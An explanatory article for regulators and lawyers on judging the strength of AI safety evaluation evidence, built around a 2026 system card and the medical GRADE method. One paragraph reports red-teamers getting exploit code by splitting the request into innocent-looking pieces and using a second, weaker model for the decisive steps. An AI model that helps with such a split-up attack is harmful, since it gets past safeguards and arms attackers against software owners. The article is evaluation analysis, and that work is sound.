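# Grading the strength of AI safety evaluation evidence for regulators and lawyers

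## What decision makers are given, and what strength of evidence means

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. Companies that build the most capable systems run dozens of evaluations before a release and publish the results, usually in a long document called a system card. Many of the people who have to read these documents, including lawyers, judges and officials who enforce AI laws, have no training in machine learning. They need to know how far a result supports a safety claim, which a test score alone does not show. A safety claim is an exact statement about a system, such as "this model does not materially help a novice attacker".

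### One release, five kinds of evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical of what decision makers are given. It was published on 1 September 2026 (the company has since released version 5.2) and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters. Fable is for the general public and blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos gives vetted users looser filters. Suppose an official receives this document and must decide whether the release calls for any action.

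A benchmark score is the easiest item to pick out. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same marking scheme. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and the human experts who sat the same test averaged 0.221. These scores measure how well the model and the experts answered exam questions. The model may also know more virology than virologists do, as the official might conclude, but the test involved no laboratory work.

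Decision makers also receive summaries from red teams, which attack a system to find out whether its safeguards fail. Anthropic contracted several red teams, and one, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits (working attack code) for publicly documented software flaws. The team got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the decisive steps.

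The file also includes a small study in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. Every team in this study had the model, so the participants' opinions have to substitute for a comparison group.

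Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, an earlier release, and better than Mythos 5. A simpler test measures how often a model avoids helping with plainly harmful requests. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time with no standing instructions, the lowest rate among the five Claude models Anthropic compared. In the consumer app, where standing instructions include safety guidance, its rate was 99.53%, 0.01 percentage points below the best. Both figures are correct, and the relevant one depends on the product the official is asking about.

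The last item is an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had ten business days of access and ran three tests of its own, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

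### Who produces the evidence

Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. This is normal in the industry; OpenAI publishes a similar safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, comparing it with one of its earlier models. Outside evaluators work on varying terms, which affect what a reader can conclude from their work. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR also says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend). A lawyer therefore could not properly cite the summary as proof that Anthropic had followed its own safety policy. The same editing terms applied to METR's (2026) summary for Mythos 5.2, published in November with observations dating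 from 23 September.

A review can also assess someone else's argument without any testing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review's text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it doesn't show what would happen if a review were harsher.

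Governments test models too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar. The American institute has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The British one, UK AISI, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025. Its automated tests are broad and take a few days, while full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants can take weeks, so the institute reserved these slower methods for models with worrying results on the automated tests. It also thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. That seems not to have changed much, since the OECD article still describes a gap between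 how models perform in tests and in use.

Part of that gap is unavoidable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluations into those that examine only a model's output and those that examine what people do with it. It points out that many of the measures in both groups are proxies. Testers do not stage a biological attack to find out whether a chatbot helps, so they measure something related, such as whether the model gives accurate protocols or shortens the planning. The reader has to judge how closely that measure reflects the help a model would give in a real attack.

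### Size, certainty, quality and action

People who ask whether the evidence in a file like this is strong, or whether the risk is low, tend to treat four questions as one: how large the risk is, how sure anyone can be of its size, how good a particular study is, and what the company or the regulator should do. An answer to one does not settle the others, and the biology chapter of Anthropic's card is an example.

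Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon. On the size of the risk, it judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of that threshold. It was not certain, partly because the red-teamers had worked with an earlier version without safety training, whose scientific weaknesses may have been worse than those of the released model. As for the quality of individual studies, in one of the most careful in the chapter, the model had to design RNA sequences from unpublished data, so it could not have seen the answers in training. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the task, marked eight attempts by the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants, and the model matched the best of them. Yet Anthropic considers success on this task necessary for the dangerous ability but not enough to show it. Its conclusion relies on softer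 evidence, mainly experts' reports that the model had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. On what to do, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 wider safeguards than it gives weaker models, even though it judged that the model fell short of the threshold.

A good study may address only part of the question, and it can be sensible to take precautions against a risk that is probably small. A one-word risk rating doesn't show whether the estimated risk has changed or only the confidence in the estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, though it still believed that its arguments probably supported the lower rating. In the same report it kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" and stated separately that its confidence had dropped.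 Someone who compared only the labels would think that the first risk had grown and the second had not changed, when what had changed in both cases was the company's confidence.

The second of the four questions is about certainty of evidence, which means how sure one may be, given all the evidence, that the truth lies on the stated side of a threshold or within a stated range. That certainty depends heavily on where the threshold is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest system card, cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In its September card, Anthropic had looked for a sustained factor of 2. Because the estimate runs from just below that threshold to well above it, it gives weak grounds for either answer, however well METR did the work. If the threshold had been 10, the same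 estimate would have been enough to conclude that the speedup was below it.

### Confidence intervals and likelihood ratios

Two numerical tools help to separate these questions. The first is the confidence interval. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses 90 of them. Another 100 requests of the same sort would probably give a slightly different refusal rate, and the interval indicates the size of this variation. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of requests. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 0.06, so the interval runs from 84% to 96%. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This is not quite the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between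 84% and 96%. With 9,000 refusals out of 10,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were drawn. If the 10,000 requests look nothing like what real attackers send, the interval stays just as narrow and the answer is still wrong. Anthropic's card gives an example of this limitation. The company merges many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Opus 5 scored 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so they do not by themselves establish which model is ahead. Anthropic obtained them by recomputing the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show how much the score depends on which of those benchmarks were included. They do not measure whether the benchmarks resemble the work of a research laboratory.

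The second tool, the likelihood ratio, measures how far a result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a red team finds no way past a model's safeguards, and a team with that much skill and time would miss a serious hole 40% of the time (an invented figure). If there is no serious hole, the team is certain to find none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5, which means that finding nothing is 2.5 times as probable if the safeguards are sound as if they have a serious hole.

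To use the ratio, a reader multiplies their starting odds by it. An official who thought the safeguards were as likely to be sound as not moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. A more suspicious colleague who started at 1 to 4, or 20%, moves to 2.5 to 4, or about 38%. They still disagree, but the test has multiplied both their odds by the same factor, so an expert can usefully report that factor to people whose starting points differ.

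A weaker team might miss a serious hole 90% of the time. Its summary could use the same words, that the testers found no way through, but the ratio would now be 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The first official's confidence that there is no serious hole should then rise only from 50% to about 53%. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs exercise gives the hours, the number of requests and the outcomes, but it does not estimate how often such a team would miss a hole that was there. Without at least a rough estimate, a reader cannot tell which of the two hypothetical teams the real one resembles.

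### From a file to a rating

So the official has to reach one judgement from a file of dissimilar material. Developers face the same problem and have no settled method either. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, calls Anthropic's marginal decisions about its thresholds "a function of vibes", while granting that most of them turn out well. The biology results for Mythos 5.2 illustrate this complaint. In two exercises with expert teams, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said that they could not have done the task in the time without the model, but the graders had not yet given any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what higher number would have crossed it. That is a fair request, because an outsider has trouble checking whether the evidence had much influence on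 a decision if nobody says beforehand which result would change it.

Older fields of policy have routines for certifying evidence, which means deciding whether a given piece is credible, and for synthesising it, which means weighing several pieces together when they may conflict. In AI, both processes are still at an early stage. Health policy has GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low and rates the strength of any recommendation separately. Anthropic's "low" lacked that separation. But evidence in health policy is mostly randomised trials and observational data, and much of the official's file is neither.

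Whether anyone can build such a rating for AI is therefore an open question, and readers would still have to understand a workable one. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists better ways of communicating results to diverse audiences among the field's needs. A judge who reads "low certainty" in a report may not understand it as the raters did. "Low certainty that the risk is small" is a warning, but the judge could easily remember it as "low risk".

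## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Before GRADE, medical organisations graded evidence under many different systems, some scientifically out of date. According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), many systems also merged the quality of the evidence with the strength of the advice, and the judgements behind a grade often went unexplained. In 2000 an informal group of researchers began work on a common method. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) reports that these organisations include Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and Cochrane, the largest single producer of systematic reviews in medicine. A systematic review searches for all the research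 on one question and sums it up by a stated procedure.

Two decades of guidance papers made the method hard to learn. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Iorio, 2026) describes considerable redundancy and some out-of-date advice in that literature. In 2025 the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a series of seven articles that restates the essentials and is now the best guide to the procedure.

### The question, the target and the starting level

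Reviewers need a precise question before they can rate the evidence. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) builds the question from four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, among patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital, do corticosteroids, compared with no corticosteroids, reduce deaths? Reviewers collect the studies that address the question and usually combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. This average is called the point estimate and comes with a confidence interval. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so they may have high certainty about a drug's effect on deaths and low certainty about its side effects.

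Reviewers also have to decide what their certainty is about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds, the null (no effect) and the minimal important difference (the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important). If the point estimate is larger than the minimal important difference, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect, and that certainty can be high.

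The minimal important difference has to be absolute. A drug that halves a risk may lower it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and patients could reasonably care a great deal about the first change and very little about the second.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies start at low, because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who do not in ways that statistical adjustment misses. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Almost nobody's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the study gave high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

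Reviewers can lower the rating from its starting level for five reasons. A serious problem usually lowers it by one level, and a very serious one can lower it by two. CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers about the method, also lets reviewers combine two lesser concerns into a single one-level reduction. The final level determines the wording of the conclusion. With high certainty, reviewers write that a treatment "has" an important benefit. With moderate certainty, they write that it "likely" has one, and with low certainty that it "may" have one. With very low certainty, they write that they are very uncertain.

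### Risk of bias

Bias is a systematic deviation from the true effect. For example, patients who know they are getting the new drug may report feeling better whether or not it works. Reviewers classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias, then check how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled estimate. If those studies dominate (Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55% or 65% of the weight), reviewers normally pool all the studies and rate the evidence down.

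If studies at low risk of bias contribute an appreciable share of the evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 1 day, while six high-risk trials found an average of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down the evidence. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all nine trials, still without rating down, because agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect on the results.

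The direction of a likely bias matters too. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, the doctors knew who was taking it, which probably made them quicker to blame it for symptoms. Such a bias would have made the drug look worse than it was, yet the trials found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers had no reason to rate down the evidence.

GRADE ratings require judgment. One review team called a trial high-risk if it had one serious flaw, while another required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

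### Inconsistency

Studies of the same question rarely agree exactly. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers to check how far the point estimates differ, how much the confidence intervals overlap, and whether the results fall on different sides of the chosen threshold. Reviewers rate down the evidence if the disagreement is large, leaves the answer in doubt and has no credible explanation.

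Thirteen trials tested whether injecting anaesthetic around the knee reduces pain after knee replacement. The average reduction was 14 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, but the results of individual trials ranged from 0 to 36. I², a common statistic that estimates the share of this variation not explained by chance, was about 95%, which is high. Because 12 of the 13 trials favoured the injection, reviewers need not rate down the evidence if they are asking whether the injection reduces pain at all. They should rate it down if they are asking whether the injection reduces pain by at least 10 millimetres, since eight trials reach that threshold and five fall below it.

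Sometimes the disagreement between studies has an explanation, such as a treatment working better in older patients. Reviewers are supposed to write down a few such explanations before they see the results, including which group they expect to benefit more, because anyone who tries enough explanations afterwards will find one that fits by chance. If an explanation proves credible, reviewers give each group its own estimate and rating.

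### Indirectness

The available studies may not match the question. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, ask how likely the mismatch is to change the size of the effect. Differences in age or sex usually do not matter much, since relative effects seldom vary between such groups. Other mismatches can make good trials nearly useless. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them far less well. Without any new trials, a World Health Organization panel decided that the old ones were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

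Evidence is often indirect because trials measure surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes people care about. For example, patients with end-stage kidney disease can suffer fractures because their bodies handle calcium and phosphate badly. A trial that measures only blood chemistry is such indirect evidence about fractures that it loses two levels of certainty. Bone density probably predicts fractures better, so a trial that measures it may lose only one.

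An unfair comparison can also distort a trial's results. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with 20 milligrams a day of an older drug, haloperidol, which is well above the recommended dose. This made the newer drugs' advantage in side effects look larger than it would have against a proper dose.

Whether evidence is indirect also depends on who is using it. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some of its 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy, and many of those invited never had one. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. That is direct evidence for an official deciding whether to send invitations, but a patient deciding whether to have the procedure needs to know the effect of the colonoscopy itself. An analysis of Norwegians who would attend if invited estimated a 45% reduction, or about 6 cases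 per 1,000, but it lost some of randomisation's protection against bias.

### Imprecision

Imprecision is the easiest of the five reasons to apply, because it depends mostly on whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. In the pneumonia review, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the threshold is a minimal important difference of 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it and the rating doesn't change. If the threshold is 10, the interval crosses it and the rating drops one level.

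Reviewers usually take off two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of steroids was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If 10 deaths per 1,000 is the threshold for an important effect, the lower dose could have an important benefit or an important harm, so the trials provide only low-certainty evidence even if they have no other flaw. Guyatt and colleagues suggest checking the rating by asking whether it would be more honest to write that the lower dose "likely" reduces deaths or that it "may". Here they think "may" is right, which corresponds to low certainty.

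A narrow confidence interval can still mislead when the trials are small and the effect is implausibly large, because later trials often fail to reproduce such effects. Reviewers then calculate how many participants a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. If all the trials together have fewer participants than that, reviewers rate the evidence down.

### Reporting bias

Core GRADE lists publication bias as a reason to lower the certainty rating of a body of evidence. Researchers and journals may lose interest in disappointing results, and companies have a financial motive to withhold them. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials. It considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a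 result, 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive.

Most reviewers have no such records, so they have to infer what is missing. They can plot each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a gap where the small unfavourable ones should be suggests that some are missing. This method works poorly with fewer than ten studies, and a gap may have other causes. Reviewers should also be wary when every study is small and industry paid for most of them. For example, a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 company-sponsored studies, the biggest of which had 234 participants. Because reviewers can rarely prove that results are missing, Core GRADE allows only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected". A verdict of "strongly suspected" lowers the rating by one level.

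### Rating up

Non-randomised studies can also gain levels if they are well conducted and have not already lost any. Reviewers consider raising the rating one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Hidden differences between the groups seldom produce effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating one level, from low to moderate.

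An effect that grows with the dose is another, less reliable reason to raise the rating. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Smoking turned out to be the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

### One outcome from start to finish

*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) includes an example table on whether probiotics can prevent the diarrhoea that antibiotics often cause in children. A summary of findings table has a row for each important outcome, up to seven, and covers both harms and benefits. Three rows from the example are shown below.

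| Outcome | Children (trials) | Without probiotics | With probiotics | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, under 5 | 1,474 (7) | 22.3% | 8.9% | 13.4 points fewer (10.1 to 15.8 fewer) | Moderate: risk of bias |
| Diarrhoea, over 5 | 624 (4) | 11.2% | 9% | 2.2 points fewer (5.3 fewer to 2.4 more) | Low: risk of bias, imprecision |
| Adverse events | 1,575 (11) | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.5 points more (1 fewer to 2 more) | Low: risk of bias, inconsistency |

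For diarrhoea in the children over 5, the four trials gave a risk ratio of 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. Multiplying the 11.2% risk without probiotics by 0.81 gives about 9%, and multiplying it by the ends of the interval gives 5.9% and 13.6%. Subtracting each result from 11.2% gives the differences in the table.

The evidence comes from randomised trials, so its rating starts at high. The trials lost track of many of the children, which creates a risk of bias and lowers the rating to moderate. The reviewers report no problem with inconsistency, indirectness or missing studies. But few children had diarrhoea, and the interval includes both an appreciable benefit and an appreciable harm, which lowers the final rating to low. The table's plain-language statement is that probiotics "may decrease" diarrhoea in this group.

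The table does not give a minimal important difference, and the result is sensitive to it. If the smallest change parents would care about is 2 percentage points, the estimate of 2.2 is just large enough to count as an important benefit, but the interval also includes an important harm, since 2.4 is more than 2. Core GRADE then lowers the rating by two levels instead of one, and the risk of bias brings it down to very low. If the smallest change they would care about is 3 points, the estimate is too small to be important, so the claim becomes that probiotics make little or no difference. The interval crosses the threshold for benefit but not the one for harm, which lowers the rating by only one level, leaving it at low after the risk of bias is counted. The same trials would lead reviewers to write "we are very uncertain" with a threshold of 2 points and "may have little to no benefit" with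 a threshold of 3.

The younger children's results look much firmer, because the whole interval is far from any plausible threshold. However, the relative reduction is 59%, which is large enough to require the check on sample size. The usual formula for the number needed per group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ is the risk without treatment and p₂ the risk with it. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. With p₁ at 22.3% and a modest relative reduction of 25%, p₂ is 16.7%, and the formula gives about 790 children per group, or 1,580 in all. The trials had 1,474, so a team that applied Core GRADE strictly would consider lowering this rating from moderate to low.

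The row on adverse events shows that the five reasons can overlap. Only 11 of the 16 trials reported adverse events, and the reviewers counted this as a risk of bias. Under Core GRADE, the missing results would count as publication bias. Counting the problem only once matters more than which heading it goes under, so the reasons have to appear beside the rating.

Tables can also include outcomes that never occurred. In nine trials of compression stockings on long flights, with 2,821 passengers, nobody died or developed a blood clot in the lung. The reviewers could not estimate an effect and left the rating blank. They add that the certainty could be high if an event does not occur among so many people, provided the trials checked for it properly.

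### From certainty to a recommendation

Systematic reviewers stop once they have produced the table, but a guideline panel goes on to make a separate judgement about what people should do. A recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and conditional (or weak) when the balance is closer. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all people would follow. Panels weigh certainty alongside other considerations, including the size of the benefits and harms and what patients value. Panels that take the view of a whole population also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity.

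High-certainty evidence does not guarantee a strong recommendation. In one kind of advanced lung cancer, good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average but causes more side effects. Some patients would accept the added treatment and others would refuse it, so Schünemann and colleagues think a panel may reasonably make only a weak recommendation.

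*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's help page for guideline authors, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, lists five recognised exceptions.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, uncertain benefit | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on evidence from seasonal influenza | For the drug |
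| Uncertain benefit, established harm | Azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Against the combination |
| Benefits apparently similar, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Clearing a stomach infection instead of giving radiotherapy for an early lymphoma | For clearing the infection |
| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly more harmful | Certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy | Against the newer drugs |
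| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, which might spread the cancer | Against testosterone |

In each of these cases, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If oseltamivir turned out to be useless against avian influenza, patients would have taken a fairly harmless drug for nothing, but if it worked and the panel had advised against it, people would have died. The panel can give firm advice because one mistake would do more harm than the other, and it can still state plainly that the evidence is poor. The entry on catastrophic harm is most likely to interest an AI regulator, since it lets a panel advise strongly against an option before anyone has established that the harm is real.

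### Tests, models and interviews

GRADE was designed mainly for treatments but has been extended to other kinds of evidence. Under GRADE, a diagnostic test counts as an intervention because using it has consequences for patients. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, a test that detects 90% of the sick and correctly clears 95% of the healthy will find 90 cases, miss 10 and raise 45 false alarms. Well-run studies of accuracy can establish those numbers with high certainty, but they don't show whether the 90 people live longer because of the test, or how much harm needless treatment does to the 45. If no study has measured those outcomes, accuracy is a surrogate for health, and reviewers may have to rate down the evidence for indirectness.

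A model calculates an outcome that nobody has observed, such as the number of cancers a screening programme would prevent over 30 years. Reviewers have to judge the certainty of its inputs and whether its structure and assumptions suit the question. If the result depends heavily on a weak input, a longer calculation doesn't make up for that. Core GRADE leaves most of this out. Guyatt and colleagues discuss modelling how a change in a surrogate would affect patients, and conclude that doing so would add only marginal rigour.

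Interviews and other qualitative studies need a different definition of certainty because they may not estimate a quantity. For example, a finding that patients stop taking a drug because they feel ashamed of it involves no number that could lie above or below a threshold. For these studies, the GRADE Working Group defines certainty as how far a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Reviewers consider the quality of the studies, their relevance to the question, whether the data are rich enough, and whether the data fit the finding.

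The Working Group discourages others from using "modified GRADE approaches" and sets minimum requirements for anyone who claims to have used the method. They must consider every reason for moving a rating up or down, rate each important outcome, and describe how they found and appraised the evidence, which should normally come from systematic reviews. Anyone who adapts the levels to AI evaluations should therefore call the result an adaptation and say what they changed.

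## Whether GRADE ratings are reliable, and the case against them

A GRADE rating depends on judgement at every step. A lawyer who receives a "moderate" rating can reasonably ask whether another competent team would have given the same one, and whether highly rated estimates hold up better than poorly rated ones. Researchers have studied both questions, but less thoroughly than one might expect for a method with so many official users. Some critics also raise objections that would apply even if raters agreed perfectly.

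### Agreement between raters

In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to three systematic reviews from their own research centre. The reviews were on bronchiolitis (a lung infection in small children), torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture, and covered 189 studies and 29 comparisons between treatments in total. Two people rated each review independently, and all four raters had at least four years' experience with systematic reviews.

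The main measure was kappa, which is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by one minus the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, raters who agree on 70% of items when chance would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Hartling and colleagues could not calculate kappa when a rater gave every item the same verdict, so they reported the percentage of agreement instead.

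| Judgement | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Shoulder tendons (24) | Hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreed | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreed | 100% agreed | 100% agreed |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% agreed | 0.18 |

The two raters agreed on only 41% of the directness assessments for bronchiolitis because one judged all 51 direct and the other judged about 30 of them indirect. Agreement on precision was poor in all three reviews. To judge precision, raters need a threshold for what counts as an important effect, but systematic reviewers did not routinely set one, and some areas of medicine have no accepted threshold. The raters were also unsure whether the usual sample-size rules applied to a finding of no difference.

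Much of the disagreement about risk of bias came from non-randomised studies, because the raters had to convert scores on another quality scale, from 0 to 9, into low, medium or high. They also disagreed about the bottom of the GRADE scale, because some reserved "very low" for questions with no evidence.

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports much higher reliability. Ten research-methods students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises, then rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by intuition and then with GRADE. For two raters, the reliability of the intuitive ratings was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72 for two raters, and to 0.84 and 0.79 for four. Reliability did not improve when pairs discussed their ratings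 and agreed on one.

Guyatt and Schünemann, two of GRADE's developers, co-wrote the study. The raters had also already considered each outcome once before applying the method, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. Still, the students did nearly as well as the insiders, which is encouraging for any field that has no experienced raters.

A checklist may help people with even less training. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, turned the guidance into specific questions and had pairs of reviewers answer them for 29 meta-analyses. Six of the seven reviewers had no formal training in GRADE. They agreed well on 70% of the questions and almost perfectly on imprecision, the item on which Hartling's raters had done badly. But the checklist's questions about imprecision were mostly factual, such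 as the number of studies, and did not explicitly cover the threshold. When the reviewers judged whether the trials' patients and treatments were applicable to the question, their agreement fell below chance. Kappa can drop that far when nearly all the answers are the same, so the figure may exaggerate the problem, but these questions do require more judgement than counting studies.

In other studies, agreement varied with the reviewers and the evidence. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues found in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* that agreement among experienced reviewers depended on how complex the evidence was. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, one reviewer worked with three partners, and the kappas for the pairs' GRADE ratings were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

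Training can greatly increase agreement between raters, at least with a related tool for judging bias in single trials. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* reports kappas from 0.00 to 0.38 for pairs of inexperienced raters with minimal training, and from 0.93 to 1.00 for pairs with standardised training. However, raters who have learned the same rules can agree on a wrong judgement.

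### Whether high ratings predict stable results

Nobody knows a treatment's true effect, so researchers check whether an estimate stays roughly the same when new trials arrive. They reason that an estimate close to the truth should not change much.

In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) took 37 Cochrane reports with outcomes whose evidence was rated high and reconstructed the evidence as it stood at earlier dates, producing 160 partial bodies of evidence. Professional reviewers in Austria, Canada and the United States rated these using an American version of GRADE, with moderate agreement (0.56). The team then compared each estimate with the evidence from later studies.

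In an earlier survey, producers and users of systematic reviews had expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to remain stable, but only 71% or 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They had expected no more than 33% of the lowest-rated estimates to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. The team also calculated a C index, which is the probability that an estimate that remained stable had a higher grade than one that changed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low ratings are too strict. This criticism came from inside GRADE, since Gartlehner belongs to the GRADE Working Group.

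The finding about high ratings is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 17 bodies of evidence. The observed 71% is 12 of 17, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 90%, which includes the expected 86%. The selection of cases also probably made the low ratings look too pessimistic, because every question in the sample eventually earned a high rating. The early, poorly rated evidence therefore came from lines of research that turned out well. The team's 2016 article, *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades*, reports the same study, so it is not a second confirmation.

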